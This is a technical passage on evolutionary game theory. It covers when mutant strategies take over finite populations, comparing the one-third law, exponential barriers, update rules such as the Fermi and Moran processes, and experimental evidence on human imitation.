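Antal and Scheuring extended this classification to the speed of takeover. They conjectured that takeover is never slower than in the neutral case if neither strategy has the advantage when rare, and never faster if selection favours takeover by both strategies. About 50,000 random sets of payoffs at each population size from 2 to 100 produced no counterexample under the Moran process.

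### When is a resident strategy stable?

Because classical evolutionary stability concerns only rare mutants, Nowak and colleagues proposed a stricter definition for finite populations. B is stable against A in a population of size N if a single A player is less fit than the B players and A's fixation probability is below 1/N. In the fourth row of the table, ALLD meets the first condition but not the second. In the last row, both strategies are stable.

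If b < d, both conditions hold once the population is large enough, because the fixation probability then falls exponentially with population size. The size required depends on the payoffs, so a large population does not by itself justify using the classical definition. Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, showed that no single population size is large enough for every game. They studied a snowdrift game for groups, in which individuals choose how much to contribute to a shared benefit. For any population size, they could construct a game in which selection opposes rare mutants with a slightly different contribution but favours their takeover. They confirmed one example, with groups of 5 in a population of 200, using 10 million simulation runs for each mutant contribution.

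This is compatible with exponential decline because the mutants can be arbitrarily similar to the residents. Near the resident contribution in these games, the payoff difference shrinks with the square of the difference in contributions, so for any given population size, sufficiently similar mutants face only a negligible barrier. Molina and Earn also found that the classical prediction holds for a given game if similar mutants would earn less than residents even when only one resident is left. Selection then opposes the mutants' takeover in all sufficiently large populations, whatever the updating rule. If the mutants would earn more at that point, whether selection opposes their takeover depends on the rule, however large the population is.

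In repeated games, the stricter definition is often too demanding. ALLC is neutral among GTFT players who make no mistakes, so GTFT cannot be stable against it. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) therefore used a weaker standard, calling a resident "evolutionary robust" against a mutant if the mutant's fixation probability is at most 1/N. A mutant can still replace a robust resident by chance, but selection does not help it do so.

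They applied this standard to generous strategies that enforce a linear relation between the two players' payoffs. Whenever the player using such a strategy earns L less than the payoff for mutual cooperation, the co-player earns χL less. Under weak selection, these strategies are robust against every other strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if

χ ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1)

which is close to one half in a large population. The most dangerous mutants cooperate fully with each other but not with the residents. If R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, then a = d = R, b = R − χL and c = R − L. In a large population under weak selection, ρ is at most 1/N if a + 2b ≤ c + 2d, which for these payoffs means χ ≥ 1/2.

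GTFT with κ = 0.5 and q = 0.1 passes this test. Against ALLD, it earns 0.55 less than it would from mutual cooperation, and ALLD earns 0.4 less, so χ is 0.73. Stewart and Plotkin reserve the name "generous tit-for-tat" for χ = 0, where q = 1 − κ, and that strategy is not robust. At a fixed intensity of selection, the requirement is less strict for large populations. If χ is above zero, the mutants just described are at a disadvantage while rare, so their fixation probability eventually falls exponentially with N.

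## How do the strength of selection and the scale of payoffs change the answer?

The fixation probability depends on the intensity of selection β and the population size N mainly through their product. A mutant that is more likely to fix than a neutral one when βN is small can be far less likely to fix when βN is large. This explains why published results appear to conflict over whether selection can favour a mutant that is at a disadvantage while rare.

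### One parameter in place of two

Write s for βN. The exact formula, in terms of the barrier function, is

1/ρ = Σ_{k=0}^{N−1} exp(sV(k/N) + βR(k))

where R(k) stays within fixed limits. Now let N grow while s stays the same, so that β = s/N shrinks. The terms βR(k) then vanish. Dividing both sides by N turns the sum into an average of exp(sV) over N evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, and this average tends to an integral:

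**Nρ → 1 / ∫₀¹ exp(sV(x)) dx**

The left-hand side, Nρ, is the mutant's chance of taking over divided by a neutral mutant's chance. If the mutant always earns δ more than the residents, then V(x) = −δx and the limit is sδ/(1 − exp(−sδ)). This is close to 1 + sδ/2 when sδ is small and close to sδ when sδ is large.

### Small βN and the one-third law

For small s, exp(sV) is close to 1 + sV, so only the average of V matters. Integrating V gives −(a + 2b − c − 2d)/6, and therefore

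Nρ ≈ 1 + s(a + 2b − c − 2d)/6

The mutant beats the neutral benchmark if a + 2b > c + 2d, which means that A players would earn more than B players in a population that is one third A. The fraction is one third because payoff differences matter more when A is rare. The difference when A's share is x has weight 1 − x in the sum, and the average of x under these weights is 1/3. Because the payoff difference is linear in x, its weighted average equals its value at x = 1/3.

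In a coordination pair, the condition becomes x\* < 1/3, where x\* is the share above which mutants earn more than residents. Nowak and colleagues derived this for the Moran process and called it the 1/3 law. GTFT among defectors meets the condition in the earlier example, with x\* = 1/9, but the cooperator in the stag hunt does not, with x\* = 1/2.

### Large βN and the exponential law

For large s, the highest part of V makes up almost the whole integral. For a coordination pair, with G = (d − b) + (a − c), the result is

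Nρ ≈ √(sG/(2π)) × exp(−sH)

Substituting s = βN recovers the exponential factor exp(−βNH) found at fixed β. The factor in front also matches the earlier one, apart from a constant that approaches 1 as β shrinks. For a dominant mutant, Nρ ≈ s(b − d), so ρ ≈ β(b − d), which is the small-β form of 1 − exp(−β(b − d)).

The two approximations can give opposite results for the same coordination pair. If x\* is below 1/3, V rises to a low peak and then falls well below zero, so its average is negative. The mutant's fixation probability is therefore above the neutral benchmark at small s, where it depends on this average, but below the benchmark at large s, where the exponential magnifies the peak.

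There is exactly one changeover because the integral, as a function of s, starts at 1 and is convex. If it falls at first, it must later rise and cross 1 once. If x\* is 1/3 or more, the integral never falls below 1, so in a large population the mutant cannot beat the neutral benchmark at any value of βN.

The value of x\* needed to beat that benchmark therefore declines as selection becomes stronger or the population larger. Chalub and Souza call it the critical frequency and calculated it numerically for N = 10,000. The integral gives these values:

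| βNG | Mutant beats 1/N if x\* is below |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.330 |
| 10 | 0.297 |
| 100 | 0.169 |
| 1,000 | 0.071 |
| 10,000 | 0.027 |

The one-third law is still a good guide at βNG = 10, where the critical frequency has dropped by only about a tenth.

### Tit-for-tat among defectors

Nowak and colleagues illustrated their result with TFT and ALLD. Their Prisoner's Dilemma pays 3 to each player for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Two players meet for ten rounds on average, and TFT loses out to ALLD only in the first. With TFT as the mutant, the total payoffs are

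a = 30, b = 9, c = 14, d = 10

TFT and ALLD are a coordination pair with x\* = 1/17. ALLD is evolutionarily stable in the classical sense, but Nowak and colleagues found that selection favours TFT replacing it in populations of intermediate size.

The lower end of the range comes from the 1/N terms in the payoffs. With these included, the weak-selection formula is

Nρ ≈ 1 + β[N(a + 2b − c − 2d) − (2a + b + c − 4d)]/6

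For TFT, the bracket is 14N − 43, which is positive for N ≥ 4. In a very small population, TFT's cooperation in the first round gives a competitor a considerable advantage. With N = 2, the defector is the TFT player's only competitor, and the condition reduces to b > c. This first-round loss matters less in longer games. Nowak and colleagues calculate that TFT needs more than 10.5 rounds at N = 3, more than 6.75 at N = 4 and more than 3 in large populations.

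The upper end of the range depends on β. The table gives values for the Fermi rule with β = 0.1.

| N | βN | Exact ρ | Exact Nρ | Nρ from the integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.19 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.044 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.00081 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8.2 × 10⁻¹² | 8.8 × 10⁻¹² |

At this intensity of selection, TFT is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over in populations of 4 to about 916. Its relative advantage is greatest near N = 135, where it is about 4.5 times as likely to do so. At β = 0.01, the range extends to about 9,400, because its upper limit is at βN ≈ 95 when β is small.

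Each population size likewise has a highest β at which TFT is favoured, about 1.2 at N = 10, 0.72 at N = 100 and 0.09 at N = 1,000. The Moran process that Nowak and colleagues used has a maximum intensity of selection, and they found some population sizes at which TFT beats the neutral benchmark right up to that maximum. The Fermi rule has no maximum, so a high enough β always reverses the advantage.

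### Which limit comes first

Many published results hold "for weak selection and large populations". Sample and Allen showed that this description is incomplete. If selection becomes weak first, the condition on β may depend on N, so β can be as small as each population size requires. If the population becomes large first, β is small but fixed, and N can be as large as that β requires. They worked out both cases for the Moran process, and the Fermi formulas give the same conditions. Leaving out exact ties, these are:

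| | Weak selection first | Large population first |
|---|---|---|
| ρ for a single A | 1/N + β(a + 2b − c − 2d)/6 | β(b − d) if b > d and a + b > c + d, otherwise zero to first order in β |
| A beats the neutral benchmark if | a + 2b > c + 2d | b > d and a + b > c + d |
| A is more likely to replace B than B is to replace A if | a + b > c + d | a + b > c + d |

The one-third law applies only to the left-hand column. With the order reversed, a coordination mutant is never favoured, however small x\* is, because b < d. Nowak and colleagues say that selection can favour such a mutant, while Assaf and Mobilia say that selection always opposes it, because they are describing opposite limits of the same formula.

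For coexistence pairs, the order of the limits can also decide whether a mutant's chance of takeover is above or below the neutral benchmark. For example, when a = d = 0, b = 1 and c = 1.5, the two strategies earn the same when 40% of the population plays A. If the weak-selection limit is taken first, A's chance is above the benchmark because 40% is more than a third, but it falls exponentially with population size if the large-population limit is taken first, because 40% is less than a half. Only the comparison between A's chance of taking over and B's is unaffected by the order.

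The order of the limits also explains part of the earlier disagreement about coexistence pairs with b − d = c − a. When β becomes small after N has become large, Sample and Allen's expression approaches β(b − d)/2. This is half the value for a dominant mutant, as Antal and Scheuring claimed.

Selection strength can also scale between these two extremes. If β = 1/√N, selection weakens as the population grows, but βN still increases like √N. A coordination mutant's chance of taking over then falls roughly like exp(−H√N), which is slower than exponential decline but faster than any power law. Within weak selection, Chalub and Souza call evolution quasi-neutral if βN tends to zero, balanced if it tends to a nonzero constant, and selection-driven if it grows without limit. The one-third law requires the quasi-neutral regime, and they point out that authors often use "weak selection" to mean only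 that regime.

*Universality of weak selection* (Wu, Altrock and colleagues, 2010) therefore expands the Fermi formula for Nβ well below 1. Even this condition assumes the payoffs are of order one. For the TFT payoffs above, the first-order formula for large N gives Nρ ≈ 3.3 at Nβ = 1, while the integral gives 2.7.

### What the diffusion approximation captures

The diffusion approximation keeps only the mean and variance of each change in the mutants' share. For the Fermi rule, this replaces βΔ in the exponents of the exact sum by

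2 tanh(βΔ/2) ≈ βΔ − (βΔ)³/12

If βN stays constant as N grows, the cubic error per state shrinks like 1/N³, so the total error over N states goes to zero. The approximation then leads to the integral above and becomes exact for infinite N. If β is fixed, the error per state does not shrink, and the total grows in proportion to N.

In the stag hunt with a = 4, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 2, the diffusion approximation at β = 1 gives a barrier height of 0.240 instead of 0.25. Through the exponential factor, this small difference makes the predicted takeover probability 2.7 times too high at N = 100 and about 17,500 times too high at N = 1,000.

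The error-function formula of Traulsen and colleagues avoids this problem. It agrees with the simplified version of the approximation mentioned earlier, which replaces the exponent with a straight line through the point x\*. Under the Fermi rule, this line is exactly βΔ in a large population. Under the Moran process, the simplification makes the approximation less accurate. Mobilia and Assaf (2009), in *Fixation in Evolutionary Games under Non-Vanishing Selection*, found that the simplified version is accurate only if selection intensity is well below N^(−1/2). In a coordination game with 100 individuals, its error for small groups of mutants was about 7% at an intensity of 0.1, but its errors were exponentially large at 0.75.

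Chalub and Souza derived a continuous formula differently, by approximating the exact sum directly using the logarithm of T⁺/T⁻, which equals βΔ under the Fermi rule. Their formula therefore has the right exponential rate both at fixed β and at fixed βN. For a dominant mutant, it also gives the correct limit 1 − exp(−β(b − d)).

At fixed β, Chalub and Souza's formula can be off by a constant factor. Their theorem requires that N times the error in the payoff effects tend to zero. Leaving out self-interaction changes each payoff difference by an amount of order 1/N, so N times the error does not tend to zero at fixed β. They remark that the fixation pattern is still the same in large populations. That is true of the exponential rate, but the constant factor was about 21,000 for the cooperator in the earlier donation-game example.

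### Average and summed payoffs

All the exponents so far use average payoffs. With summed payoffs, the same β has the effect of (N − 1)β, and the exponent becomes approximately

**βN²H**

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma of Traulsen and colleagues, with payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 2 and N = 20, a cooperator's total payoff is always 21 less than a defector's. With the summed payoffs that they used,

ρ = (e^{21β} − 1)/(e^{420β} − 1)

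The probability that a single mutant takes over is 0.0036 at β = 0.01 and 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ at β = 0.1. With average payoffs, it is 0.045 at β = 0.01 and 0.014 at β = 0.1.

The choice matters even more when the population size varies. A β of 0.01 for summed payoffs is equivalent to 0.19 for average payoffs at N = 20, but not at N = 40:

| | N = 20 | N = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoffs, β = 0.19 | 0.0036 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
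| Summed payoffs, β = 0.01 | 0.0036 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

Doubling the population divides the probability by about 47 in the first row and by about 93,000 in the second.

Summing payoffs also changes the results that do not involve an exponential decline. A dominant mutant becomes almost certain to take over a large population, because its initial advantage grows with the number of co-players. The square-root law for mutants that gain only from each other no longer holds, because each additional mutant adds a fixed amount to the others' payoffs, rather than an amount that shrinks as the population grows. For example, with κ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a secret handshaker with a free signal takes over a population of defectors with probability 0.15, whether the population has 100, 1,000 or 10,000 members.

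If a player's own cooperation does not change its payoff (κ = 0), the takeover probability also no longer scales as 1/N. A cooperator's total payoff is then 1 less than a defector's in every state, because it cannot meet itself and so meets one fewer cooperator than a defector does. At β = 0.1, a single cooperator's chance of takeover is 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ at N = 100 and 3.9 × 10⁻⁴⁵ at N = 1,000.

Whether to sum or average payoffs depends on how many games individuals play before they revise their strategies. Summed payoffs make sense if that number grows with the population and the gains accumulate. If each individual plays a fixed number of games, m, regardless of population size, summing only multiplies β by m, and all the laws for average payoffs still hold.

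The size of individual payoffs also matters. Nowak and colleagues asked how likely a mutant can be to replace a strategy that is strictly the best reply to itself (d > b) if the payoff a can be arbitrarily large. Under the Fermi rule, the upper limit on this probability in a large population is 1/(1 + exp(β(d − b))), which approaches one half under weak selection. If a is large enough, the mutant needs to be copied only once, because two A players earn far more than everyone else. The exponential law holds for any given set of payoffs with d > b, but no single population size makes takeover unlikely for all of them.

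### Comparing β between papers

The effect of a given β depends on the size of the payoffs it multiplies. The equivalent β for average payoffs in a donation game with benefit 1 is the published β times the number of games over which the paper adds up payoffs, times the benefit in the paper's own units. If the paper gives a noise level K, its β before this conversion is 1/K.

The Prisoner's Dilemma of Traulsen and colleagues is a donation game with benefit 2 and cost 1, with 2 added to every payoff. The added 2 has no effect under the Fermi rule. On the scale used by Tkadlec and colleagues, its β = 0.1 therefore becomes 0.1 × 19 × 2 = 3.8, with κ = 0.5. Tkadlec and colleagues call β = 10 intermediate, which is about 2.6 times the converted value, although the unconverted values differ by a factor of 100.

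Payoff scale also matters in repeated games. The TFT payoffs above are totals over ten rounds, so β = 0.1 there is equivalent to β = 1 with payoffs per round.

After the conversion, βNH shows whether a barrier matters in a given population, so two studies with the same β but populations of 50 and 5,000 may be in different regimes. The scale of payoffs stops mattering only when selection is so strong that, as Traulsen and Hauert note, an arbitrarily small payoff difference has the same effect as a large one.

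### Is selection weak or strong in practice?

The usual argument for weak selection comes from genetics. Traulsen and colleagues, following the geneticist Tomoko Ohta, write that most evolutionary changes are nearly neutral. Wu and colleagues add that one phenotype often has only a slight advantage over another. A single game may also contribute little to an organism's overall reproductive success.

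This is a good argument for a small β, but the one-third law requires a small βN. With an advantage of βδ = 0.001 in a population of 100,000, βNδ is 100, so selection matters far more than chance. The case for the quasi-neutral regime is therefore much stronger for small populations than for large ones.

Social learning can involve much stronger selection, because people may see who is doing well and copy them deliberately. Traulsen and colleagues treat cultural imitation as the extreme in which β tends to infinity. But much weaker selection can still make it very unlikely that a worse strategy takes over. If people copy someone who uses a better strategy with probability 0.6, and someone who uses a worse one with probability 0.4, then the number of mutants with a worse strategy is always 1.5 times as likely to fall as to rise. In a population of 100, a single such mutant takes over with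 probability 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸. For βNδ to be about 1 in this population, the two copying probabilities would have to be 0.5025 and 0.4975.

Experiments have not established what β is for people. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment that suggests some aspects of weak selection in how people update their strategies. In other experiments, it is unclear whether people copied success at all. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* had people play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a lattice, and more than 70% of their actions matched the most successful action in the neighbourhood. But in simulations where players always imitated their best neighbour, cooperation either disappeared or became almost universal, and never settled at the level observed in people.

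Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, found a match of around 75%, but explain that such figures can mislead because defection was almost always the most successful action nearby. Anyone who defected, for whatever reason, therefore appeared to be imitating the best neighbour. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) found little to no evidence in earlier work that people copy more successful opponents in such games.

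The overview *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory* reports that some theorists have concluded from experiments that people imitate quite differently from how the models assume. One alternative is that people respond to their own previous action and to how many of their neighbours cooperated. Fitting the Fermi rule to such behaviour would still produce a value of β, but that value could change with the mix of strategies in the group. If it did, it could not be used to predict takeover in a larger population.

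## Do other rules of imitation and reproduction give the same result?

Experiments have not settled whether people follow the Fermi rule, so it matters how much the exponential law depends on it. Under any rule that changes the number of mutants by at most one per step, a barrier still determines whether the probability of takeover falls exponentially with population size. But the barrier's height differs between rules, and in some games the rule also determines which strategy is more likely to replace the other.

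### The exponent for any one-step process

The exact formula for 1/ρ is a sum of products of γ(i), the probability of losing a mutant divided by the probability of gaining one. Suppose that in a large population this ratio depends only on the mutants' share x. The logarithm of each product is then close to N times the function

W(x) = ∫₀ˣ ln(loss rate / gain rate) dy

If the ratio is continuous and never zero or infinite, the largest-term argument works as before:

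**ρ = exp(−N × W_max + o(N))**

where W_max is the largest value of W(x) for x between 0 and 1. Assaf and Mobilia call W the "action", and Chalub and Souza call it, up to a constant factor, the "fitness potential". Under the Fermi rule, the logarithm is −βΔ and W equals βV.

Another common rule is linear imitation. *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts* calls it the "local update process" in a 2007 comparison of several such rules. With β scaled to match the Fermi rule for small payoff differences, an individual copies with probability

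1/2 + β × (role model's payoff − own payoff)/4

This is a valid probability only if β times the payoff difference stays between −2 and 2.

In the Moran process, individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness, which can be a linear function of the payoff π, such as 1 + βπ, or an exponential one, exp(βπ). The table compares the rules at β = 1 in the stag hunt used earlier (a = 4, b = 1, c = 3, d = 2).

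| Rule | Loss rate / gain rate | W_max |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi | exp(−βΔ) | 0.250 |
| Linear imitation | (2 − βΔ)/(2 + βΔ) | 0.262 |
| Moran, exponential fitness | exp(−βΔ) | 0.250 |
| Moran, linear fitness | (1 + βπ_B)/(1 + βπ_A) | 0.089 |
| Copying only those who earn more | infinite if Δ < 0, zero if Δ > 0 | infinite |

In a population of 100, the exponential factor is 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ under the Fermi rule, 4 × 10⁻¹² under linear imitation and 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ in the Moran process with linear fitness. The last value is much larger because the background fitness of 1 makes the relative differences in fitness smaller. A lone cooperator has fitness 2 and the defectors around it have fitness 3, so the logarithm of the ratio is 0.41 instead of 1.

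### Why exponential fitness gives the same probabilities as the Fermi rule

With i mutants of fitness f_A and N − i residents of fitness f_B, the Moran process has

T⁺(i) = i f_A / [i f_A + (N − i) f_B] × (N − i)/N

T⁻(i) = (N − i) f_B / [i f_A + (N − i) f_B] × i/N

Dividing the second line by the first gives f_B/f_A. If fitness is exp(βπ), this ratio is exp(−βΔ(i)), as under the Fermi rule. Since the fixation probability depends only on these ratios, it is the same in both processes for every game, population size and β. The time to fixation can differ, because it depends on the values of T⁺ and T⁻, not just their ratio.

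No other standard pair of rules matches in this way, as Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2015) proved in *Fitness-based models and pairwise comparison models of evolutionary games are typically different*. Suppose that mutants always earn x and residents always earn y. The fixation probability then depends on a single ratio and falls as that ratio rises, so two processes can agree only if their ratios do. For a fitness function f and a copying probability g that depends on the payoff difference, this means

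f(y)/f(x) = g(y − x)/g(x − y)

The right-hand side depends only on the difference between x and y, so f must be exponential. If the probabilities of copying in the two directions also add up to 1, g must be the Fermi function.

The mismatch depends on whether the rule responds to payoff differences or to ratios of fitness, not on imitation itself. Wu and colleagues also showed that every fitness function has a matching imitation rule if the probability of copying can depend on each payoff separately. Under this rule, an individual copies a role model with probability f(role model)/[f(role model) + f(own)], where f is fitness.

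### When takeover is impossible

If individuals never copy someone who earns less, a mutant that starts at a disadvantage is certain to disappear, and one that earns more in every mixed population is certain to take over. In a coexistence pair, the mixture lasts forever, so both fixation probabilities are exactly zero.

Linear imitation also makes a takeover impossible if β is so large that the copying probability reaches zero in some state the mutants must pass through. An exponentially small takeover probability is very different over a long time, because a takeover can still happen if enough mutants appear.

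### Two rules that favour different strategies

In an example with a = 6, b = 0.1 and c = d = 3, fitness in the Moran process equals the payoff, as Antal and Scheuring assume. Residents always earn 3. In a large population, mutants earn 0.1 + 5.9x, where x is their share of the population. They earn less than residents until x reaches 0.49, so this is a coordination pair.

Under the Fermi rule, the barrier heights are 2.9²/11.8 = 0.713 for a single A player and 3²/11.8 = 0.763 for a single B player. A is therefore more likely to replace B than the reverse, as a + b > c + d implies for a large population. If self-interaction is excluded, A has this advantage only when the population exceeds 60.

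In the Moran process, the barrier function is

W(x) = ∫₀ˣ [ln 3 − ln(0.1 + 5.9y)] dy

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.434 at x = 0.49, then falls to 0.237 at x = 1. A single B player is more likely to take over than a single A player because it starts near x = 1 and faces a barrier of 0.196, compared with 0.434 for A.

| | Fermi rule, β = 1 | Moran process, fitness = payoff |
|---|---|---|
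| Exponent for one A player | 0.713 | 0.434 |
| Exponent for one B player | 0.763 | 0.196 |
| ρ for one A player, N = 100 | 5.2 × 10⁻³³ | 2.2 × 10⁻²¹ |
| ρ for one B player, N = 100 | 7.0 × 10⁻³⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

At this population size, A is 7 times as likely as B to take over under the Fermi rule, but B is about 130 billion times as likely as A in the Moran process.

A earns 2.9 less than B when rare and 3 more when common, so the differences nearly cancel, with a slight advantage for A. The ratios favor B, because A earns a thirtieth of B's payoff when rare and only twice B's payoff when common. The Fermi rule in effect compares the strategies' arithmetic mean payoffs over all mutant shares, which are 3.05 for A and 3 for B. The Moran process compares their geometric means, which are 2.37 and 3.

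Adding the same number to all four payoffs has no effect under the Fermi rule, but it brings the fitness ratios in the Moran process closer to 1. In a large population, adding a little more than 26 makes A the more likely winner in the Moran process too. Defining fitness as 1 + βπ has the same effect when β is below about 0.038.

In large populations, all rules that use only payoff differences favor the same strategy, as long as higher payoffs make copying more likely. Under these rules, reversing the sign of a payoff difference reverses the sign of ln γ without changing its size. Contributions from equal and opposite differences therefore cancel along the straight line from b − d to a − c, and the strategy with the larger advantage at its better end is always more likely to take over. Linear imitation thus favors the same strategy as the Fermi rule, although the exponents differ.

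When two strategies can coexist, the choice of rule can reverse which one is more likely to take over. Chalub and Souza point out that a strategy can make up almost all of a stable mixture and still be almost certain to go extinct. For example, with a = 0, b = 1.03, c = 0.01 and d = 1, the two strategies balance when 75% of a large population plays A. Under the Fermi rule with β = 1, a single A player in a population of 1,000 is e¹¹, or about 60,000, times as likely to take over as a single B player. In the Moran process with fitness equal to payoff, a single B player is about 28,000 times as likely to take over as a single A player. The last B players are hard to eliminate in the Moran process because A players then earn almost nothing, so B has a very large relative advantage even though the payoffs differ by only about 0.01.

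### What weak selection makes universal

These disagreements disappear when selection is weak enough. In 2010, Wu and colleagues expanded the fixation probability in powers of β for general imitation rules and general fitness functions. To first order, the game's effect differs between them only by a constant factor, which is 2g′(0)/g(0) for a copying probability g and f′(0) for a fitness function f with f(0) = 1. Rescaling β removes this factor, so the one-third law holds for all these rules if the factor is positive.

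At second order, imitation rules based on payoff differences still agree after the same rescaling, but the Moran process generally differs from them because its second-order term has an extra part proportional to f′(0)² − f″(0). This part depends on the payoffs themselves, not just on their differences, and is zero for exponential fitness.

The first-order result also fails if small payoff differences have no first-order effect on copying. Wu and colleagues give the example g(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z³)), which has zero slope at z = 0. The game then affects ρ only at order β³. For a coordination pair in a large population, that term gives a threshold for x\* of about 0.377 instead of one third.

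Huang, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics*, note that a negative factor would reverse the one-third law. This is mathematically correct, but the factor is negative only if higher payoffs make reproduction or copying less likely, so the reversal does not occur in models where more successful strategies spread.

Under strong selection, the possible values of ρ differ between the Fermi rule and the Moran process. As β tends to infinity for a fixed game and population size, the Fermi rule allows only the limits 0, 1/N, 1/(N − 1), and so on up to 1/2 and 1. With fitness 1 + βπ, the Moran process can approach any value between 0 and 1, because the fitness ratio approaches the ratio of the payoffs. The 2015 paper includes a game with 10 individuals in which stronger selection at first raises the mutant's chance under both rules. As selection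 strengthens further, the chance falls to zero under the Fermi rule but continues to rise in the Moran process.

### When everyone updates at once

In the Wright-Fisher process, each of the N members of the next generation independently becomes an A player with probability i f_A/[i f_A + (N − i) f_B]. Neither the exact formula for ρ nor the integral W applies to this process.

*Moran-type bounds for the fixation probability in a frequency-dependent Wright-Fisher model* instead gives upper and lower bounds for a dominant mutant. Suppose that the residents' fitness, as a fraction of the mutants', always lies between r and R, with R below 1. Then

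[1 − exp(−2s)]/[1 − exp(−2sN)] ≤ ρ ≤ [1 − exp(−2S)]/[1 − exp(−2SN)]

where s = 1 − R and S = (1 − r)/r. Both bounds have the form of the Fermi result for a constant payoff difference.

Reversing the roles of the strategies gives the probability that a dominated mutant takes over, which falls exponentially with population size at a rate between 2s and 2S. For a mutant whose fitness is always 0.9 times that of the residents, the rate is between 0.200 and 0.222. In the Moran process the probability also falls exponentially, but at about half that rate, −ln 0.9 = 0.105.

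The fixation probability of a dominant mutant also differs between the Wright-Fisher and Moran processes. In a large Wright-Fisher population, it is the positive solution p of p = 1 − exp(−λp), where λ is the ratio of the mutant's fitness to the residents' while the mutant is rare. With λ = 1.1, this is 0.176, compared with 0.091 in the Moran process, where lifetime offspring numbers vary more. The two processes can still lead to the same diffusion equation in large populations under weak selection, but only if selection and time are scaled differently (*Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, 2025).

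In the paper's example, the probability that a single mutant fails approaches 0.577 as the population size N grows. Values fitted to the simulations were 0.698 for N = 10, 0.591 for N = 100 and 0.578 for N = 10,000. The bounds do not cover coordination or coexistence pairs, in which neither strategy is always fitter.

### Games with more than two players

If individuals play in groups of n, the payoff difference is a polynomial in the mutants' share of degree up to n − 1, rather than a straight line, and can change sign up to n − 1 times. The barrier function can then have several peaks, and the highest one determines the exponent.

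Consider a game for three players in which everyone receives a benefit of 1 if at least two of them cooperate, and cooperating costs κ. A player's cooperation makes the difference only if exactly one of the other two cooperates. In a large population, a cooperator's payoff advantage is therefore 2x(1 − x) − κ, and

V(x) = κx − x² + 2x³/3

For κ = 0.4, cooperators earn less than defectors when they make up less than 28% of the population, more between 28% and 72%, and less again above 72%. V rises to 0.048 at 28%, falls to 0.018 at 72% and rises to 0.067 at 100%. Under the Fermi rule, a single cooperator's fixation probability therefore falls like exp(−0.067βN).

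Cooperators that pass the first peak settle into a long-lasting mixture at 72%, from which the population may either return to all defectors or become all cooperators. Becoming all cooperators requires a climb that is higher by 0.067 − 0.048 than the climb back, so this step adds only that difference to the exponent, not the full second climb. At κ = 0.375 the two peaks are equally high, and below that cost the first peak determines the exponent.

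Two-player games cannot have this pattern of disadvantage, advantage and renewed disadvantage. Chalub and Souza found that with two balance points, the long-term behaviour of a large finite population can differ greatly from the replicator equation's prediction, even when selection is weak.

### Why networks are harder

On a network, the chance of gaining or losing a mutant usually depends on where the mutants are as well as how many there are. Ten mutants in a tight cluster have fewer resident neighbours than ten scattered ones, and earn different payoffs. So there is no single ratio γ(i) for each i, and no function W(x) to integrate. An exact calculation may have to distinguish up to 2^N arrangements instead of N + 1 states.

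The state of some networks is simple to describe. On a ring, the descendants of a single mutant form one unbroken block, so their number is enough. On a star, where one central individual is linked to all the others, the centre's strategy is also needed. da Silva and Souza (2022), in *Continuous approximations for the fixation probability of the Moran processes on star graphs*, use single differential equations or systems of them to approximate the fixation probability for large stars under weak selection.

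For most other networks, results rely on stronger simplifications. Pi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations*, study networks in which everyone has k neighbours. Individuals die at random, and their neighbours compete to fill the gap. For the donation game, the analysis recovers the known rule that selection favours a cooperating mutant if κ < 1/k, whereas in a well-mixed population it does not for any positive κ. The derivation assumes weak selection and uses pair approximation, which tracks neighbouring pairs but not larger patterns. It gives the condition for ρ to exceed 1/N, but not how fast ρ changes with N at a fixed β.

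### How people copy in an experiment

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) tried to measure the copying curve directly. They divided 400 first-semester biology students into 25 groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma on a four-by-four grid with its opposite edges joined, so everyone had four neighbours. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other 10 they changed every round.

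In each round, players chose either to cooperate with all four neighbours or to defect against all four. From each pairing, a player earned 0.30 euros if both cooperated, 0.10 if both defected, 0.40 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing for cooperating with a defector. After each round, players saw their own payoff and their neighbours' actions and payoffs.

The fit was based on the difference between a player's payoff and that of the most successful neighbour who had chosen the other action. The probability of switching to that action rose with the payoff difference, and a Fermi curve fitted the data with β = 1.20 ± 0.25. If the payoffs in the fit were in euros, this corresponds to β ≈ 1.4 for average payoffs in a donation game with benefit 1. Even for a group of 16, βN is then about 23, well outside the range where the first-order formulas apply.

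But one symmetric curve fits the data poorly. Separate fits for cooperators and defectors required an additional constant, which shifts the curve sideways. In these fits, when a cooperator and a defector are equally successful, the cooperator switches with probability 0.53 and the defector with probability only 0.31. If people in a large well-mixed population copied in this way, the general formula would give cooperators an exponent of ln(0.53/0.31), or about 0.5, even if everyone always earned the same. A barrier can therefore come from a bias in copying as well as from payoffs.

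Players also often switched strategy when none of their neighbours offered an example to copy, which cannot happen under the Fermi rule without mutation. A correlation between payoffs and switching does not prove that people copied success. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues reanalysed these data and noted that defectors can appear to imitate success merely because defection usually pays best.

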